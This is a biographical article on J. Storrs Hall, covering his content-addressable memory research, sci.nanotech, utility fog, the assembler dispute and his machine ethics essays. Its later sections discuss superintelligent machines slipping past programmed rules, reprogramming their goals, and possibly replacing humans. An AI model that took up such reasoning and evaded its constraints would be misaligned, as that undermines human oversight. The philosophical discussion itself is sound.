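# J. Storrs Hall: from nanotechnology to machine ethics

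## Computer architecture at Rutgers and the sci.nanotech newsgroup, 1973–1997

John Storrs Hall, who signs his books J. Storrs Hall and his messages "JoSH", is an American computer scientist and writer on future technology. He worked on computer hardware design at Rutgers University in New Jersey until 1997. For much of that time he also ran sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and products with atomic precision. Readers of popular science know him mainly for utility fog, an imagined material made of microscopic robots. In 2000 he published a web essay, "Ethics for Machines", arguing that intelligent machines will need consciences. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Hall counts it among the seminal works of machine ethics, the study of how machines could themselves act morally. In 2009 and 2010 he was president of the Foresight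 Institute, the main organisation promoting molecular nanotechnology.

Hall's first computing job, in 1973, was as a systems programmer at Drew University in New Jersey. He took a BA in mathematics there in 1976 with a thesis titled "Proof and Knowledge". In 1977 he moved to Rutgers as a research assistant and stayed for two decades, from 1985 as computer systems architect in its Laboratory for Computer Science Research. Outside grants paid for a compiler for the telecommunications company ITT, then for work on optical computing for the US Air Force, and from 1989 to 1995 for a memory project under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He received his doctorate in 1994. Saul Levy, his partner on the Air Force and DARPA grants, supervised the thesis, *Associative Processing: Architectures, Algorithms, Applications*.

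### Associative processing

Ordinary computer memory is like a wall of numbered pigeonholes. A program can read hole 4,071 directly, but to find the hole that holds a particular name, it has to check one after another unless someone has sorted or indexed them. Content-addressable memory (CAM) takes the name as the query. Each entry has its own comparison circuit, the memory sends the query to all of them at once, and the circuits for matching entries signal a match. A search of a million entries takes no more steps than a search of ten. However, every circuit uses electricity on every search, and power consumption is the technique's main bottleneck, according to *Content-Addressable Memory Introduction*, a guide to such chips and their use in internet routing.

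Associative processing adds a small processor to each memory entry, so that the memory can calculate as well as match. In *A General-Purpose Cam-Based System*, Hall (1981) presented a memory that programs could address by number or by content, a programming language for it called CAML, and algorithms from several fields. Hall claimed that CAM was a practical way to use the parallelism of the new, densely packed chips for general purposes, and that programmers would find it easy to understand. He did not try to outperform specialised hardware at its own tasks.

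*Content Addressable Memory Project* (Hall, Levy and colleagues, 1991) illustrates the basic operation with eight cells that hold the numbers 2 to 9. The instruction "add 2" goes to all eight, and one step later they hold 4 to 11. Each cell also has an activity bit, and a cell whose bit is 0 ignores the instruction. If the second, fifth and eighth bits are 0, the same instruction changes the original numbers to 4, 3, 6, 7, 6, 9, 10, 9. A program can therefore set the bits by searching, then calculate only on the entries that matched.

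Hall also says that he published the first parallel version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm for CAM, but only his CV supports the claim that it was the first. The algorithm finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other point by tracking the shortest distance found so far to each. In every round it picks the unfinished point with the smallest distance, treats that distance as final, and checks whether a route through that point shortens the distance to any of the others.

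An example, not Hall's own, shows what CAM adds. Four towns are joined by roads A–B of length 4, A–C of 1, C–B of 2, C–D of 8 and B–D of 5. Each town has a cell that stores the shortest distance from A found so far and the lengths of the town's roads. At the start B holds 4, C holds 1 and D holds nothing. The memory finds the smallest value, C's 1, and broadcasts it. Every unfinished cell adds the length of its road from C and keeps the result if it is shorter, so B drops to 3 and D gets 9. In the next round B has the smallest value of the unfinished cells, and D drops to 8.

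With four towns the gain is trivial. With a thousand, the sequential version needs about a thousand rounds, each examining up to a thousand towns, or roughly a million steps. The CAM version needs the same number of rounds, but the work in each does not depend on the number of towns. The search for the smallest value is also parallel. The memory goes through the binary digits from the left, and at each digit, if any active cell has a 0, it switches off the active cells that have a 1. For 32-bit numbers this takes 32 passes, regardless of the number of cells.

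By the 1990s the Rutgers group had a second argument for putting processors into memory. Smith, Hall and Miyake (1993), in *Rutger's CAM2000 Chip Architecture*, put the growth of processor speed at 75% a year and that of memory speed at only 7%, so processors would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. They proposed sending less data to the processor. To average *k* numbers, a conventional machine moves all *k* to the processor, whereas the CAM2000 would add them inside the memory and send only the sum. The design uses a binary tree of simple adders above the memory cells. If eight cells hold the numbers 2 to 9, the first level of adders produces 5, 9, 13 and 17, the second 14 and 30, and the third the total, 44. The 1,024 cells planned for each chip would need only ten levels. A second pass, down the tree, gives each cell the sum of all the numbers to its left.

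In the 1991 simulations, changing the value of an unbroken run of equal cells took 19 instructions regardless of memory size. The team had chosen this problem because the machine was not designed for it. Parsing an arithmetic expression, which tested the kind of symbolic work they hoped to use the machine for, took 66 instructions per round, and more deeply nested expressions needed more rounds. In the worst case, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the length of the expression, and much of the advantage disappeared. These were simulated instruction counts, based on the assumption that an operation on the whole tree takes constant time. Smith and colleagues later estimated that such an operation would take 120 to 184 gate delays, compared with 50 for a step within one cell, on a chip meant for the technology of the year 2000.

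Hall writes in his CV that his dissertation's analysis of speed and delay "may have contributed to the collapse of the field" in the mid-1990s.

### Reversible logic and agoric control

Two other interests from the Rutgers years reappear in his nanotechnology work. One is reversible logic, computing that destroys no information. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate loses information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that each lost bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. This is negligible in a desktop computer. But nanotechnologists were discussing computers smaller than a cubic micron that perform a billion operations a second, and a cubic centimetre full of these, each losing 100 bits per operation, would give off some 300 watts at the theoretical minimum. Reversible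 circuits avoid this minimum because they keep enough information to run backwards. Hall's CV lists him as co-inventor of adiabatic logic, in which voltages change gradually so that most of the energy flows back to the supply, "independently but concurrently" with Athas and with Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In 1993 he presented "Nanocomputers and Reversible Logic" at a Foresight conference.

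The other is agoric control, from the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. It runs a computer system as a market in which programs bid for resources, with no central controller to assign them. A program that urgently needs processor time offers more for it, and when a resource is scarce, its price rises and other programs look for something cheaper. Hall says he invented the idea independently in the mid-1980s, taught a seminar on it and set students to build a version, but did not publish. The published credit belongs to Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, who wrote three papers on it. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990) recommended these papers for machines with a trillion processors. In 1998, Hall wrote with Louis Steinberg and Brian Davison about automating engineering design by combining agoric methods with genetic methods, which breed better solutions from the best of earlier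 ones.

### Drexler's nanotechnology and the Foresight Institute

Drexler, an American engineer, had set out the case for molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The central idea is the assembler, a proposed device, far too small to see, with a robotic arm that would hold reactive molecules in place to control exactly where each chemical bond forms. Hall adapted his summary of the idea from papers by Drexler and Merkle for sci.nanotech's *Nanotech FAQ part 1 of 4* (1997). It starts with the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads genetic instructions and strings amino acids into proteins, as a programmable molecular factory that already exists in nature. An assembler would do the same in three dimensions and with many kinds of bond.

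Conventional chemists mix molecules in solution and let them collide, which Hall's summary compares to shaking a box of radio parts and pulling out a radio. An assembler would work in a vacuum. To join two molecules, a tool tip that strongly attracts hydrogen would remove one chosen hydrogen atom from each, and the assembler's arm would then bring the two bare spots together to bond. The arm would be about 100 nanometres long, with a worst-case error at the tip of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres. The whole device, including its computer, should weigh less than a thousandth as much as a common bacterium. It could also build copies of itself. The economic argument rests on this ability, by analogy with potatoes, which are extremely complex but cost well under a dollar a pound because they reproduce.

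Hall wrote in his summary that the easiest self-copying machines to build would be inflexible and need special fuels. One able to live in the wild would be like a car that can go off-road and run on tree sap, which could be built with enough work but would hardly come about by accident. Deliberate misuse, above all in war, seemed a likelier cause of catastrophe. The summary deals with the danger of what people do with machines and does not discuss how a machine might itself behave well, which was Hall's subject in 2000.

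All of this was calculation, and the central part still is. Chemists have since won Nobel Prizes for molecular machines, but *1989*, the Foresight Institute's look back at its first conference, describes self-reproducing systems as a frontier not yet reached. The meaning of "nanotechnology" was also in dispute. Garfinkel (1990) reported in the *Whole Earth Review* that the director of a national laboratory at Cornell used the word instead for making ever smaller devices with the chip industry's methods.

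The Foresight Institute was founded in the year *Engines of Creation* was published. *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) gives the institute's goal as "preparing for future technologies" and lists Drexler as president, Chris Peterson as secretary-treasurer, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the advisers. The issue gives a fair idea of the circle Hall had joined. Peterson proposed freezing tissue from endangered species so that a later technology could restore them from their DNA. Merkle discussed how many bytes a human memory holds, on the premise that the mind is like a program running on the brain. The issue also reported on a ten-week course Drexler had taught to about fifty students at Stanford.

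### sci.nanotech

Hall brought that newsletter to a wider public. Usenet, the largest discussion system on the internet before the web, was a bulletin board with no central computer. Each site passed new messages to its neighbours until all had copies. Anyone could post directly to most of its groups, but messages to a moderated group went first by email to one person, who decided whether to release them. Hall moderated sci.nanotech from a Rutgers address.

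The earliest dated post found so far is Hall's reprint of *Update* No. 4, from 15 April 1989. The group was older, since Hall remarks at the top that he has hacked the text out of a Macintosh file "as usual". *Engines of Creation* had defined the group's original charter.

By 1997 Hall had explicit rules for posts. He wanted them to be technical, informational or "reasonably informed speculation", in that order of preference, and he refused politics, personal attacks, chain letters and one-liners, "no matter how witty". To explain the rules, he cited a paper by Drexler on the weak position of a field that was abstract and technical, had no working devices to show, and promised revolutionary changes. Such a field attracts nonsense that can discredit it. Hall replied to people whose posts he rejected, unless they had sent junk. He also trimmed long quotations and kept an archive of posts and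 papers at Rutgers. For people without Usenet access he ran a mailing list, with a branch for those who wanted only the technical items. The ban on politics cannot always have been strict, because *Thread Notes for '92* (SunCat, 1992), a reader's digest of the year's discussions, begins with one called "Nanowar", on whether wars have economic causes.

Much of the newsgroup's material in 1989 and 1990 came from Foresight or its friends. In July 1989, *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (Merkle, 1989) announced an invitation-only meeting of about 150 people at Stanford that October. An earthquake the week before the meeting forced most of the sessions to move to a hotel in Palo Alto. In August 1990 Hall posted *Update* No. 9 in eight parts. One part, *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions* (Shafer, 1990), reported that Gerald Feinberg, a Foresight adviser, had called for the "broadest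 possible public debate" on the ethics of nanotechnology. Hall did not post No. 8 until October, after what he called "a major fight with macintosh formats". Besides the news of agoric software, it had an essay by John Cramer on nanotechnology in science fiction. The essay covered novels about runaway microbes and Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", the point at which accelerating technology becomes impossible to predict. Cramer, too, thought human malice and stupidity were a greater danger than runaway machines, and he mentioned a built-in counter to limit how many copies a device could make.

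The group also carried criticism of Foresight. In *Nanotechnology Reference List*, a post that Hall approved, Thearling (1989) complained that many people in the field talked up hypertext and the use of knowledge but did very little to get information out. He thought the institute should have led the way, but it had few publications and not even a basic reading list. He had compiled one himself, and he asked other readers to add to it.

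His own notes from these years are short and mostly about file formats. In one, at the head of the August 1990 reprint, he wrote that he would be away for a week at the International Society for Individual Liberty (ISIL) conference in San Francisco and would like to meet any readers who were going. ISIL was a libertarian organisation, so his interest in markets evidently extended beyond their use in computing.

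Hall says he moderated sci.nanotech for ten years. He was still signing its FAQ as moderator on 10 January 1997, the year he left Rutgers. If the ten-year figure is exact, he started no earlier than January 1987 and stopped no later than April 1999.

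## Utility fog and the book Nanofuture, 1989–2006

Hall thought of utility fog while driving to work, as he recounts in *Utility Fog: The Stuff that Dreams Are Made Of* (1993), a popular account that he evidently expanded later. He noticed his seat belt and wondered how good a seat belt nanotechnology could make. A car protects its passengers by crumpling, which gives them a longer distance in which to slow down, but Hall disliked having to wreck the car. In a car as roomy as a living room, the passengers could slow down inside the cabin instead. Inspired by the form-fitting foam in cases for delicate equipment, he imagined filling the cabin with a foam of tiny robots that would give way to every movement but hold the passengers firmly in a crash.

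Hall wrote that a person could then take a 100-mph impact "without messing your hair". This is too optimistic. Stopping evenly from 100 mph over two metres subjects the body to about 50 times the force of gravity for almost a tenth of a second. Supporting the whole body would make this force much less dangerous than a seat belt does, but would not remove it.

There is little evidence for the 1989 date often given for utility fog. In 2019 an editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Utility fog* reported finding a 1989 Usenet post by Hall that contained the idea, but did not quote it. Another post by Hall, *smartsuit, anyone*, from February 1990, compares a computerised spacesuit in a 1981 novel by L. Neil Smith with one in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which has a thousand layers of active machinery in each millimetre of glove. The post shows that Hall was interested in materials full of tiny machines,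 but it does not mention fog, so it does not settle whether he had the idea in 1989. io9's interview with Hall, *Why "utility fogs" could be the technology that changes the world*, dates the concept to 1993.

In December of that year he published a full technical description, *Utility Fog: A Universal Physical Substance*, in the proceedings of NASA's Vision-21 conference. *Utility Fog, Part One* appeared in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* in 1994, and in 1996 he contributed a chapter on the subject to an MIT Press collection.

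### How the fog works

A foglet has twelve arms and a body about the size of a human cell. With its arms extended, it measures about 100 microns across, the width of a thick human hair. Each arm telescopes instead of bending at an elbow. A strong motor extends and retracts it, while weak motors at the base aim it but cannot push a load. Each arm ends in a three-fingered gripper. Two foglets join by interlocking their fingers, and the joint carries force, electricity and optical signals.

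Foglets have twelve arms because of the lattice they form. In a tight stack of oranges, each orange touches twelve others. Foglets at rest sit where the centres of the oranges would be, and their arms form the struts between them. These struts make triangles, which keep their shape even with hinged corners, whereas a hinged square can fold flat. With only six arms, foglets would form a lattice of squares, and each arm would need three strong motors, one for its length and two for its angles, or 18 in all. With twelve arms, each arm needs only one, or 12 in all. The extra arms also allow a foglet to let go of some neighbours and take hold of new ones while the rest carry the load.

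Most designs for molecular machines use diamond, which is stiff and strong but, being carbon, can burn. A cloud of diamond robots would expose so much surface to the air that Hall compared it to a "fuel-air explosive". He therefore gave the foglets a shell of aluminium oxide, which cannot burn because its aluminium has already combined with oxygen. A flame would still vaporise any foglet it touched, but the fire cannot spread as long as vaporising the shell takes more energy than the carbon parts inside release when they burn.

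The foglets' programs determine what the fog feels like. Each foglet senses the force along each of its arms. If it lets an arm lengthen when something pulls and shorten when something pushes, the mass is soft. If it resists up to a certain force and then lets go, the mass is hard and brittle. To imitate a liquid, a foglet lets its arms give way but keeps their total length constant. When one arm reaches its limit, the foglet releases the neighbour on that arm and grabs another. If the total length can also change with the force, the mass behaves roughly like a gas.

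Hall describes two ways of making an object from this material. In "naive" mode, each foglet has its own place and function in the object, like a cell in a body. If a chair moves, its foglets move with it. In "fog" mode, the foglets fill the whole room and stay where they are, and a moving chair is a pattern that passes through them, as a picture of a car crosses a television screen without any pixel moving. The foglets at the chair's leading edge switch from imitating air to imitating wood, and those it leaves behind switch back.

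Foglets that represent empty space constantly simulate the airflow and move as the air they displace would have moved. A person could therefore walk through a room filled with foglets without feeling them. The foglets take up about 10% of the volume in the NASA paper and 3% in the popular account, which leaves plenty of air to breathe.

### The numbers

Most of the quantities follow from the spacing of 100 microns. An inch is 254 times as long, so a cubic inch holds 254 × 254 × 254 foglets, or about 16 million. A cubic metre holds a trillion.

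The fog can move quickly because the motions of its many layers add up. In each arm, a motor turns a billion times a second. Gears reduce this to ten million turns a second of a screw that advances one micron per turn, so the arm changes length at 10 metres per second. When fog flows, each layer of robots pulls itself hand over hand along the next at this speed. There are ten layers to a millimetre, so the speed changes by 100 metres per second across each millimetre of thickness. In the popular account, Hall halved the speed per layer to 5 metres per second.

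Hall based his strength estimate on crystals that withstand a pull of 100,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Only about 1% of the fog's structure resists a pull in any one direction, so the material as a whole withstands about 1,000 psi, roughly the same as soft polythene. Its density is 0.2 grams per cubic centimetre, between those of balsa wood and cork, so enough to fill a room of 50 cubic metres would weigh ten tonnes. The popular account gives the weight of a foglet as 20 micrograms, which must be a slip, since a cubic metre would then weigh 20 tonnes. The density implies about 0.2 micrograms.

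Hall calculated that fog moving under full load would use 700 kilowatts per cubic centimetre if every arm's motion wasted its energy. A pressure of 1,000 psi exerts a force of about 690 newtons on one square centimetre, and moving against that force at 10 metres per second takes 6.9 kilowatts. A cubic centimetre contains 100 layers, so the total is 690 kilowatts, close to Hall's figure. Hall said "it just won't do", comparing the power to that of a pistol cartridge as it fires.

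Hall avoided the problem by recovering the energy. When one layer pushes on another, the arms that receive the push can run their motors as generators and recover nearly all the power not spent on moving an object. Hall assumed losses of about ten parts per million, which would reduce 700 kilowatts to 7 watts. Most tasks would also need far less than full load. For example, the pressure under a floating person is less than a thousandth of the maximum. Because the power going out and the power coming back do not match at every instant, each foglet stores a little hydrogen to cover the difference.

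The computers were harder to deal with. Even with reversible logic, each would give off a few nanowatts of heat, or a few kilowatts per cubic metre of fog. Hall rated the necessary cooling "somewhere between substantial and heroic", though workable if the computers went on standby whenever the fog stood still. Messages would travel at only 50 metres per second if each foglet had to receive, process and pass them on, so Hall suggested setting up direct optical paths through many foglets at once.

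### What fog could not do

Hall listed the fog's limits. It could not imitate hard metal, such as a drill bit, or anything both strong and thin, such as a parachute. A fog fire would feel warm from a few feet away, but a hand in the flames would feel no hotter. Fog food would be like sand or sawdust. Fog could feel like air but would look like thick fog, so anyone inside would need holographic goggles to see a picture of the room.

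Foglets are too coarse to handle atoms, so they could not copy themselves. This removes the most familiar fear about nanotechnology, that runaway machines would turn the world into more of themselves, but it means something else has to make the foglets. Hall imagined a machine the size of a breadbox that would produce enough for a house. A house needs about a quadrillion foglets, which would cost $10,000 at a hundred-billionth of a dollar each. The price would be that low only if the factories could cheaply copy themselves.

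No such factory existed, and neither did the parts it would assemble. Hall assumed mechanical computers a cubic micron in size that could execute a billion instructions per second, and motors that could convert a billion watts per cubic centimetre. He took both from the calculations in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Hall thought engineers could already build foglets a foot across to serve as moving scaffolding for a skyscraper, but that they would be far too expensive.

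Toth-Fejel (1996) gave a friendly but doubtful outside assessment of fog in *LEGO(TM)s to the Stars*. He compared it with simpler designs for shape-changing machines and judged its parts to be within the limits of conservative engineering. He expected software to be the hardest problem, because no existing protocol could manage a network with so many members. He also warned that pieces of broken foglets might jam the arms of working ones and break those too. He called Hall's design the DeLorean of its field, great but too far ahead of its time, and bet on simple cube-shaped robots instead. Hall later agreed about the software. He told io9 that the hardware would be the easy part and that a team of experts might need five years to develop the most basic algorithms. He still expected fog around 2030, and by 2040 at the latest.

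### Who controls the fog

The NASA paper also deals with control. Hall begins with the film *Forbidden Planet*, in which an ancient people, the Krell, build a machine that can project objects and forces anywhere at a mental command. The machine also carries out their unconscious wishes to destroy one another. Hall warns that fog would give people similar powers, and he proposes rules to contain them.

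Hall thought fog should act only on fully conscious, unequivocal commands. Each person should have exclusive control of the foglets within some distance of their body, and two people's zones should merge only if both agree. Nobody could then use fog to strike someone else, and he thought this one rule could prevent most violent crime in a city built of fog. The fog could also enforce ownership by physically preventing anyone from carrying off another person's property.

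Hall acknowledged that thieves could still use fraud and hacking. That is a large exception, because the same software would enforce the personal zones, and anyone who could alter it could remove them. His popular account also fits badly with his rule about commands. In the account, he looks forward to fog that responds to extremely subtle gestures and can "almost" read its user's mind, and he himself compares it to the Krell machine.

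The other problem was how to direct the robots once someone had given a command. A single cubic inch of fog is a network of 16 million processors, and Hall called hierarchical control with human oversight "hopelessly inadequate" for it. Control would have to be local, spread across the network and able to survive failures. He suggested agoric methods, the computing markets he had worked on at Rutgers, as one solution. People would decide what the fog should do, within fixed rules, but nobody would supervise how the robots did it. Toth-Fejel pointed out that engineers did not know how to recognise when a distributed control system had gone out of control, or what to do about it.

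In 1993, seven years before "Ethics for Machines", Hall was thus asking how to govern machines that humans could not supervise. His scheme relied on limits on what users could order the fog to do, and it did not require the fog itself to tell right from wrong.

### The dispute over assemblers

Only molecular nanotechnology could make foglets, so the case for fog depends on whether assemblers are possible, even though foglets themselves would not do chemistry. The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he declared self-replicating "nanobots" impossible. He argued that an assembler would need several fingers around one tiny spot to control a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky,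 because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

Drexler responded in an open letter, which Baum (2003) printed with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and do not need to be held separately. Enzymes and ribosomes also build precisely without fingers.

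Smalley accepted that a device with enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but he argued that the known enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. He said that Drexler should explain if he meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, since chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, not a solvent, would bring molecules together. Controlling where they meet would prevent most unwanted reactions, and chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could serve some of the functions of a solvent or catalyst. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different product.

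In his last letter Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually not be the intended one. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and a robot arm can control only a few of the many directions in which they could stray. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

By the end, Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how long that list was. Drexler had detailed calculations but no working device. Smalley had good reasons to expect difficulty, but he had not shown that the list was too short to build an assembler. The Foresight Institute reported that Smalley now agreed assemblers could use tools like enzymes, but it omitted his main condition, water. In 2004 a writer in The New Atlantis wrote that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's nanotechnology. This was fair, but the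 lack of a disproof does not show that the machines would work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that Smalley's two objections apply to building by positioned chemistry, not to self-replication as such.

Nobody had built a foglet or a general-purpose assembler by 2026. Laboratories have made modular robots that link up and rearrange themselves, but these are much larger and simpler than foglets. In *Nanotechnology*, a primer for policymakers, Hall (2024) still treats industry based on atomically precise machines as a future revolution.

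### Nanorex and *Nanofuture*

In 1998, after leaving Rutgers, Hall became a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Palo Alto. In 2004 he co-founded Nanorex, which developed software for designing molecular machine parts, and he was its chief scientist until 2005. That year he also presented an analysis, written with Drexler, of a rotor for sorting molecules. In May 2005 he proposed a "space pier", a giant structure for launching craft into orbit cheaply.

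His first book, *Nanofuture: What's Next for Nanotechnology*, came out in 2005 with a foreword by Drexler. By then companies were selling fine powders and coatings as nanotechnology, but Hall wrote about molecular machines. He divided their development into five stages. In the first, which had already arrived, scientists can image individual atoms and move them to a limited extent. In the fifth, tiny robots can reproduce and learn from experience. One chapter covers utility fog. He also predicted thin suits that would keep their wearers comfortable in the tropics or the Arctic, and artificial antibodies that would destroy bacteria and viruses in the blood.

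Hall admitted that the technology would be dangerous but opposed a ban in the United States, because other countries or groups would then take the lead. Drexler had told Smalley something similar, comparing a failure to develop molecular manufacturing to unilateral disarmament. The argument holds only if molecular manufacturing is possible and a rival could develop it first. It also applies only to a ban by one country, not to an international agreement.

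The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Nanofuture* (2005) called the book "a gripping read" for people excited by nanotechnology's promises, but described the suits and antibodies as "more realistic" than the fog. Daniel Moore, in a *Nanotechnology Law & Business* review quoted by the Foresight Institute, found the book comprehensive and recommended it as an introduction. It won Foresight's Communications Prize in 2006. Foresight had spent twenty years promoting the book's ideas, so the prize is little evidence of what sceptics thought of it.

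## The turn to machine ethics, 2000–2007

Hall began writing about the morality of machines five years before *Nanofuture* came out. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he traces his interest partly to his childhood. His father, a minister, often lectured and questioned him about right and wrong and people's duties to one another. Hall also went to school in Mississippi in the 1960s, while the country was arguing over who deserved equal treatment. He thought that ethics had made little progress in forty years except in including more people, while technology had changed almost beyond recognition.

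His other reason was nanotechnology. Hall estimated that computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of 1.5 a year since 1950. That compounds to a factor of about 600 million over fifty years, which he rounded up to a billion. He expected molecular manufacturing to continue the trend and to make robots cheap too. He also expected computers and then robots to match human intelligence, and some to far exceed it soon after, leaving people as "the lower-order creatures". In his 1993 paper on utility fog, he had relied on limiting what people could order machines to do, but this helps only while people give the orders.

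Hall tried out a draft of "Ethics for Machines" on the Foresight Institute's members at a weekend called "Confronting Singularity", in Palo Alto in May 2000. The guest list relayed in Grigg's *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* (2000) included Drexler, Minsky and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up some dangerous technologies. According to the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), Peter Voss, another member, ran a session on the danger that an AI able to redesign itself might also reprogram its main goals. Hall published the final version of his paper on the web that June. Drexler strongly recommended it, and the Foresight Institute asked readers in a short notice, *"Ethics for Machines" paper*, whether Hall should expand it into a book.

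### Ethical evolution

Hall's theory of human morality, which he calls ethical evolution, starts from a comparison with language. Children absorb the grammar of the language around them without anyone stating the rules, because their brains are ready to learn grammars of a certain kind. Hall thinks people also inherit an instinct to learn moral codes. The instinct limits which codes they can learn, and their culture supplies the code. People who lack a workable code invent one, just as people without a common language develop a creole.

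Evolution could favour such an instinct because what is best for each person is often bad for the group. Suppose, in an example that is not Hall's, that ten herders share a pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 10 but takes 2 from every herder, including the owner. Adding a cow leaves its owner 8 ahead, so every herder adds one. Each then gains 10 but loses 20, and ends up 10 worse off. A taboo on extra cows would prevent this loss, but only if the herders obeyed it against their own interest. Before science, people also could not see many of the slow effects of their actions, so a rule could help them without anyone knowing why.

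Hall argued that groups with useful rules grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, so their codes spread even if the rules first arose at random. Genes for "follow the rules, and kill those who break them" may spread too. He concluded that "the codes are smarter than the people are", because they contain lessons about long-term effects that nobody worked out. He therefore distrusted attempts to replace inherited morality with calculation. He warned that people who rewrite their own codes begin by bringing them back into line with self-interest.

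### From moral codes to a duty

Hall rejected the obvious way to make intelligent machines safe, which is to program them with special rules that protect humans, like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He argued that a machine smarter than its programmers would find a loophole, reinterpret the rule or reprogram itself. He thought a general ethics would last better, because the machines would need it too. They would live among other intelligent agents and face the same conflicts as the herders, and they would probably want to build machines smarter than themselves.

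Hall thought machines needed a conscience, a built-in faculty that learns a moral code and obeys it even against apparent self-interest. He counted any system that runs on rules as a machine, and his example of a powerful one without a conscience was the corporation. A corporation has to obey the law, but it also lobbies to change the law, and nothing inside it learns the standards of the society around it. Hall thought machines might evolve consciences unaided, but only after many societies of AIs had ruined themselves by fighting, and he did not want to wait for that.

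Hall went on to argue that if people can build machines that are morally better than humans, "we are bound to do so", because such machines would take better care of everything people value. He drew on the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it. Rawls would choose the society whose worst position is least bad. Hall argued that if places are assigned at random, one should choose the society whose average position is best. He reasoned that adding wise and kind "robotic demigods" to a human society raises the average, since the chooser might be one of them and they would help everyone else.

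However, a society of demigods alone would have an even higher average, so Hall's version of the experiment gives a reason to create superior machines but not to keep people.

### Description, prescription and the place of humans

Voss replied in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, apparently later in 2000. He objected that Hall ruled out a morality derived by reason, condemned self-interest and overlooked the importance of intelligence and consciousness to morality. His most serious charge was that Hall confused description with prescription and never defined or justified "group dynamism", the goal Hall's theory implied.

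The essay supports him. Hall's claim that codes spread when societies prosper is descriptive, but he also equates the general good with the "fitness or dynamism of the society", and he judges that corporations are probably moral because Western societies have been more dynamic since they had them. A successful conqueror's code would pass the same test. Hall even lists slavery among the codes that have proved viable while giving people unequal standing. He did not approve of slavery, but his theory gives him little basis for objecting to a slave society that flourishes.

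Hall does not seem to have published an answer. His practical warning still holds despite the criticism, since machines more powerful than people and without a conscience would be dangerous under almost any moral theory. The duty to build moral superiors is harder to defend, because it requires a standard for "superior" that goes beyond success.

It is also unclear whether a flourishing society of machines would have room for people. Hall based his hope on the tendency of moral codes to include more and more groups, because groups that merge gain in trade and security. But he added that this tendency holds only where opposing forces, such as competition for resources, are not too great. Humans and machines would both need energy, materials and space, so the tendency would protect people only if machines gained more from cooperating with humans than from taking what humans use.

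In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall answered with the economic law of comparative advantage, which holds that two people can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him twelve widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

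The arithmetic is right, but Joe is worth only half an hour a day to you. If the resources that keep him alive could run a second copy of you, the copy would do eight hours' work, sixteen times as much. Comparative advantage shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than replacing him. People cannot copy themselves, but Hall expected AIs to reproduce by copying their programs. He also suggested that AIs might refuse to deal with humans because they found them too dishonest and selfish, and wrote that "we would deserve it".

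### The 2006 lecture

In December 2006, Hall gave a lecture on how a machine could keep behaving well after redesigning itself. The lecture, given in Florida at a colloquium run by the Terasem Movement, had the same title as his essay, *Ethics for Machines*. He used a simple model of a mind with two parts. A world model predicts the result of each possible action, and a utility function scores the predictions so that the machine can choose the best-scoring action. The machine can correct its world model by comparing predictions with events, but it has no such check on its utility function, because that function is its only standard of good and bad.

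Hall's answer was to look for invariants, the mathematical term for properties that stay the same while the thing that has them changes. Designers should give a machine good traits at the start that it would have reason to keep. Hall argued that knowledge is one such trait, since it helps with any goal. Planning far ahead is another. An early chess program that looked too few moves ahead would take a pawn with its queen and then lose the queen. Hall reasoned that a machine among intelligent neighbours, if it looks far enough ahead, will see that they are likely to discover its cheating, and so will tend to be honest.

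Hall added self-interest, because a machine that cares what happens to it has a reason to avoid provoking others. He also added the ability to prove itself trustworthy. An AI could do this by publishing the code of its utility function, which would let others check its motives without learning everything it knew.

Hall took his evidence that honesty can be advantageous from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments between programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. With the usual scores, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cheating always scores higher in a single round, whatever the other player does, but cooperative programs can do better over ten rounds. A program called tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's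 last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat programs score 30 each, and two constant cheats score 10 each. When tit-for-tat plays a constant cheat, the cheat gets 14 and tit-for-tat gets 9. If players meet at random, tit-for-tat does better on average once it makes up more than one seventeenth of the population, about 6%.

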